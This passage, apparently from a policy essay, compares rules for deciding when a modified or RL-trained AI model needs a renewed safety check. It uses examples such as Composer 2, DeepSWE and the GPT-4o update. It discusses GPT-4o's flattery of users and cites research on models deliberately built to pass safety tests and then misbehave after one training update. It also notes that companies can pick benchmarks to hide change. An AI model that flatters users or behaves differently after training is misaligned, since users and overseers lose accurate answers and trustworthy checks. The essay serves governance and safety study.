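- **Harmless retraining for style:** an invented publisher spends an afternoon on RL that rewards a model for short sentences and British spelling, and nothing else about the model changes.

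A good rule would require a thorough check of Composer 2, some test of the GPT-4o update and at least a quick look at the customer's agent. It would require nothing from the publisher.

### Counting compute

The EU's one-third criterion catches only one of the four, Composer 2. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty with a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. Anything above 10^22 would need approval in advance. The draft explicitly includes RL and treats all further training of models that predate the treaty as post-training.

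To get approval, a developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and agree in writing. They could ask for checkpoints during the run and stop it if the model showed worrying abilities. The cap on post-training targets models whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think governments could prevent large modifications.

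These limits would affect much of the training in the published cases. At 35% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, 10^22 FLOP costs about $16,000, so DeepSWE's $18,000 run would have needed approval. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero together used roughly 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the cap, although R1 alone would fall below it. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, Cursor's training used about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 85 times the cap. The customer's job would still be far below the limits. OpenAI has not published the compute used for its GPT-4o update, which could be above or below them.

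Using the treaty to get renewed checks would sacrifice a great deal, because its purpose is to stop AI from advancing. Its drafters concede that it would mean giving up useful capabilities and that the political will for it does not exist. A government could still use the 10^22 figure as a threshold for requiring companies to register a training run, without banning anything.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This is a good reason to use compute when deciding whether to permit a run, but a weaker one when deciding whether to repeat a check, because by then the model exists and somebody can test it.

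Compute is also a poor guide to the size of an improvement. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques that improve a model after pre-training. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

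### Measuring behaviour

As an alternative, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a model as new when its behaviour differs enough from the original's, and describes two ways to measure the difference. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the paper, but outside experts wrote it, so it does not represent the Commission's view.

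One way is to compare capability profiles. A profile rates a model's level in four broad cognitive domains, and the distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences:

distance = Σ |original level − modified level|

If the original is at level 3.0 in every domain and the modified model is at 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.6, the distance is 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this sum over the largest single difference because it adds up across updates that push in the same direction. Ten updates that each raise one level by 0.1 give a distance of 1.0 from the original. A gradual change would therefore eventually cross the threshold, as long as the authority kept comparing the modified model with the original.

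The other way is to compare the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, using a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each version gets 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71. Identical models that were certain of every answer would score 1, and unrelated models would score about 0. The full measure is more sensitive because it uses the probability each model gives to every option.

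Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because a new general-purpose model should differ from the old one across many tasks. They accept that a profile may hardly change when a model improves at only a few specific tasks. This is a serious drawback for agentic RL, since companies often want exactly that kind of improvement. A profile would probably miss the change in the customer's agent, and might miss the change in Composer 2 unless the four domains reflect the ability to finish long programming jobs. Comparing answers to the right questions could reveal narrower changes, although multiple-choice questions are an odd way to test an agent.

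Both methods would rightly ignore the publisher's new style, but they would probably also miss GPT-4o's flattery, because it is a tendency rather than a capability. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave this for future work. They also leave the threshold to policymakers, so no one can yet use the framework to decide a case.

They call the testing "moderately burdensome" but give no price. In DeepSWE's training, 512 attempts at programming problems cost about $90 in chip time, so four attempts at each of 500 test problems would cost roughly $350, or 2% of the cost of the training run. A larger model would cost more to test, but also more to train. The expensive part is specialist biology questions, outside testers and people to read the rollouts.

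The framework suggests reducing testing by finding easy measurements that predict the change in behaviour. A regulator would take a common method, such as RL with an adapter, vary the compute and data, and measure how much the profiles changed. If compute or data reliably predicted the change, the regulator could set a threshold in it for that method. This seems worth trying, but the prediction may not be reliable for RL. DeepSWE's method nearly doubled a model's score with one collection of problems but achieved little with two others.

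### Adding a review of consequences

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, who teaches operations management at Oxford, want to combine the two approaches. Under the test they propose in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), a modifier becomes a provider if it exceeds the one-third criterion *or* if "consequence scanning" reveals a major risk. Consequence scanning is a structured review of whom a change might harm and how. It draws on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are.

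They considered two simpler options. They argue that exempting every small run would be wrong, because even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment. Requiring full tests after every run would be too much for companies without the staff to do them.

In the paper's examples, a small run on well-chosen industrial data does not count as a substantial change, but an equally small run on hate speech does. A "task reorientation that meaningfully changes how the model behaves" would also count, and turning a chat model into an agent fits that description. RL from human or AI feedback generally counts unless tests show that the risks have stayed the same. If the publisher used another model to grade the style, that presumption could apply to its training.

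Hacker and Holweg wrote the test for outsiders who modify a model, but a review of this kind might have helped OpenAI in April 2025. If somebody had asked what could go wrong when users' approval became part of the reward, they would probably have thought of flattery. The review would have taken an afternoon and would have worked only if somebody asked that question.

For RL, the review has to cover the grader as well as the data. DeepSWE's training problems were ordinary programming tasks, and no one could have predicted from reading them how much the model would improve. In a service where the customer keeps the grader private, only the customer could do the review properly.

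The proposal is more lenient about what the company must do next. After a substantial modification, the company would assess the risks in proportion to the change. After a minor one, it would only have to document its analysis. Small firms could use templates and codes of practice, but they would remain liable for any harm. Hacker and Holweg also want developers to deposit original models in a voluntary repository, so that anyone could run the same tests on the original and modified versions and see which company had introduced a fault.

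They supported another trigger from the AI Office's consultation paper, which would have made a company a provider if its training first took a model past 10^25 FLOP. The Commission left this trigger out of its final guidelines.

### Who should have the duty?

Williams and colleagues at the research institute GovAI start by asking who should act. They compare duties on modifiers, duties on original developers, and a lighter option that relies on voluntary guidance and liability law.

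Duties on modifiers would let a regulator deal directly with a company like Cursor, but there are a great many modifiers. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already held more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They therefore propose limiting the duties to companies that modify an already regulated model and either have knowingly weakened its safeguards in a significant way or have another reason to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, much better performance at tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. These companies would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

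For compute, they suggest an initial threshold as high as 10% of the one that brings original developers under regulation. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10^24 FLOP. Composer 2 probably exceeds this, while R1 would have fallen far below it. The customer's agent would count only if it had become much better at something like finding security flaws.

Duties on original developers work best where the developer keeps the weights. A regulator could require OpenAI or Microsoft to vet customers, watch for dangerous training data, and run extra checks on any job that uses more than, for example, 10% of the original compute. Almost every customer's job would fall below that threshold, so a duty to run an agent benchmark after tool-use training would be more useful. With open weights, the original developer can do little after release, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They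 also worry that developers might respond by forbidding modifications, or have a subsidiary do their training to avoid restrictions on it.

Guidance and liability cost the least, but neither makes anyone repeat a check. Courts can act only after somebody has been harmed, and the victim may struggle to prove that the retraining was the cause. According to Hacker and Holweg, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this somewhat easier to prove, and a company that substantially modifies a model can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive covers only death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law.

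Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now. They would include duties on original developers in any regulation, and add duties on modifiers only if harm shows they are needed. In early 2025 they found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm. Their caution is fair to small companies, but it is less convincing for open-weight agents that are good at cyberattacks, because a regulator that waits for the first serious harm cannot then recall the weights.

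### Four simpler rules

A rule requiring **a renewed check after any agentic RL** would be easy to understand, and companies would know in advance that it applied. It would catch Composer 2 and the customer's agent and exempt the publisher. It would miss the GPT-4o update, which involved no tools, and agents trained by imitation. A rule covering training in tool use by any method would be harder to avoid.

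Even that would not cover a company that gave an unchanged model new tools. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing every update in the configuration that users will get, including its memory, tool policies and workflows, because these can change behaviour even when the weights stay the same. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) ties the amount of retesting to how much of the model has changed, with targeted tests for partial changes. How much has changed is a sensible basis for deciding what a company can undo, but it would be a mistake to use it to set the amount of retesting after RL, because a tiny adapter can have as much effect as full training.

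**Checks at fixed intervals** do not require anyone to declare or notice a training run. They suit slow drift, and their cost is predictable. But the flattering version of GPT-4o was withdrawn within days, so a check every six months would almost certainly have missed it, and the publisher would have paid for tests that found nothing. The rule also has to state the interval as a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's promise to review its risk assessments "periodically" and after significant modifications. It gives the company 10% for explaining how it accounts for post-training, because the promise only implies that such training would lead to new tests.

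**An approved plan of future changes**, like the FDA's predetermined change plans, would suit a company that retrains often in the same way. The publisher could get approval once and then update its style every month. But the same training can turn out differently each time. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) ran each of 36 fine-tuning recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. One recipe was for a model that detects false answers, and its runs differed only in their random seed. Most scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required standard and several were little better than guessing.

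Choi and colleagues propose that developers publish how often a training recipe fails. A recipe that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row, so developers would need about 59 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. For DeepSWE, 59 runs would cost over $1 million. Choi and colleagues' experiments trained classifiers from labelled examples, and RL may be more or less erratic. Either way, testing the result of each run is far cheaper than proving that the recipe is reliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict limits on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

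**Worst-case training before release**, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, is the only one of these rules that can stop dangerous open weights from getting out. There is a mathematical argument for it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no amount of questioning can establish that a model will still behave well after further training. Take two layers of a model that multiply an input by W₁ and then by W₂. Replacing them with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ leaves every answer the same, because A and its inverse cancel out:

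W₂A⁻¹ · AW₁ = W₂W₁

But the two versions respond differently to training, and with a suitable choice of A, a single update on harmless data can produce a forbidden answer. The team also built language models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy or honesty and then failed badly after one such update. An assessor therefore has to train a model to find out how it responds to training. The team trained these models to fail in this way, so the result does not show that ordinary models are as fragile.

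A worst-case test still covers only the training that the tester tries. Moonshot might have had to match Cursor's whole training budget to anticipate Composer 2 fully. The test would be more useful against cheap modifications, which other rules tend to miss.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses or flags needlessly | Who pays | What an inspector must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
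| One-third criterion | Composer 2 | GPT-4o update, customer's agent | Modifier | Compute for the original and the modification |
| Cap on post-training | Composer 2, perhaps the GPT-4o update | Customer's agent | Developers, and governments that run inspections | Compute, code, data and where the chips are |
| Capability profiles | Composer 2, if the domains reflect long tasks | GPT-4o update, probably the customer's agent | Whoever must test the model | Results for both versions |
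| Individual answers | Narrow changes, with the right questions | Flattery, skill at long tasks | Whoever must test the model | Both versions' answers, ideally with probabilities |
| Compute plus consequences | Composer 2, and others if the reviewer asks the right question | May flag the publisher | Modifier | Compute, data, grader and the written review |
| Duties on modifiers | Composer 2, and the customer's agent if it is much better at a high-risk task | GPT-4o update | Modifier | The original model, and what the modifier knew |
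| Duties on original developers | Customer's agent, if the tests cover tool use | Most of Composer 2 | Original developer, and its customers through prices | Training jobs and tests before release |
| Guidance and liability | Nothing in advance | All renewed checks | Victims first, then whoever is liable | What caused the harm |
| Any agentic RL | Composer 2, customer's agent | GPT-4o update, agents trained by imitation | Whoever orders the training | Tasks, tools and graders |
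| Fixed intervals | Lasting changes, eventually | Short-lived updates; flags the publisher | Whoever supplies the model | Date and version of the last check |
| Approved plan | Changes outside the plan | Bad results from an approved recipe, unless each run is tested | Trainer, and the body that approves plans | The plan and the results of every run |
| Worst-case training | Cheap modifications, before release | Later methods and larger budgets | Original developer | How hard the developer tried |

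### Compute or behaviour?

Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly say that tests of behaviour are easier to manipulate and depend on someone choosing the right test, whereas a compute figure doesn't. A company can choose a benchmark on which its model has hardly changed, and an honest tester can miss a change by using a different harness or testing the wrong kind of behaviour.

A compute threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If it were low enough to catch DeepSWE, it would also catch a lot of harmless training. Raising it enough to spare small companies would let a model's score double without triggering a renewed check. Companies can also keep their training just below any threshold.

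Each rule is probably best used at a different stage. Every release could get cheap automated tests, with expert review only after a large change from the last version that outsiders examined. This would suit modifiers as well as original developers, because any company knows when it is releasing changed weights. The tests should include long tasks that use tools, and questions about tendencies such as flattery. They must be separate from the scores the developer used to choose the model, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* also recommends. To protect against bad tests, heavy use of compute would also trigger expert review, even if the tests found nothing.

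Other industries already base their checks on the size of the change. Williams and colleagues point out that a drug maker in the EU can make minor changes to a medicine after notifying the regulator, but needs approval for major ones. A company that makes a major change to somebody else's aircraft design needs a supplementary certificate. For robots and other AI with a physical body, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes targeted tests after minor changes, and a renewed evaluation when a change affects the system's physical authority or core behaviour. It adds that a better average benchmark score is not enough to justify releasing an update.

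Even the cheap tests are a burden for the publisher, less because of the $350 than because it must employ someone who can run them and interpret the results. Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs hurt small firms most and could leave the market to large ones. They also expect the quality of safety work to fall if too many companies need the same few experts.

It would be better to exempt weak models than small firms, because a small team can make a large change to a strong model. If the original is so weak that no plausible training would make it dangerous, nobody needs to test a modified version. For stronger models, the fine-tuning service could run the tests as part of every job, as OpenAI already did with its 13 content categories. The publisher would then pay a few dollars more and not have to handle the tests. A company that trains open weights on its own hardware would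 have to run the tests itself, but a public body could supply them ready to use.
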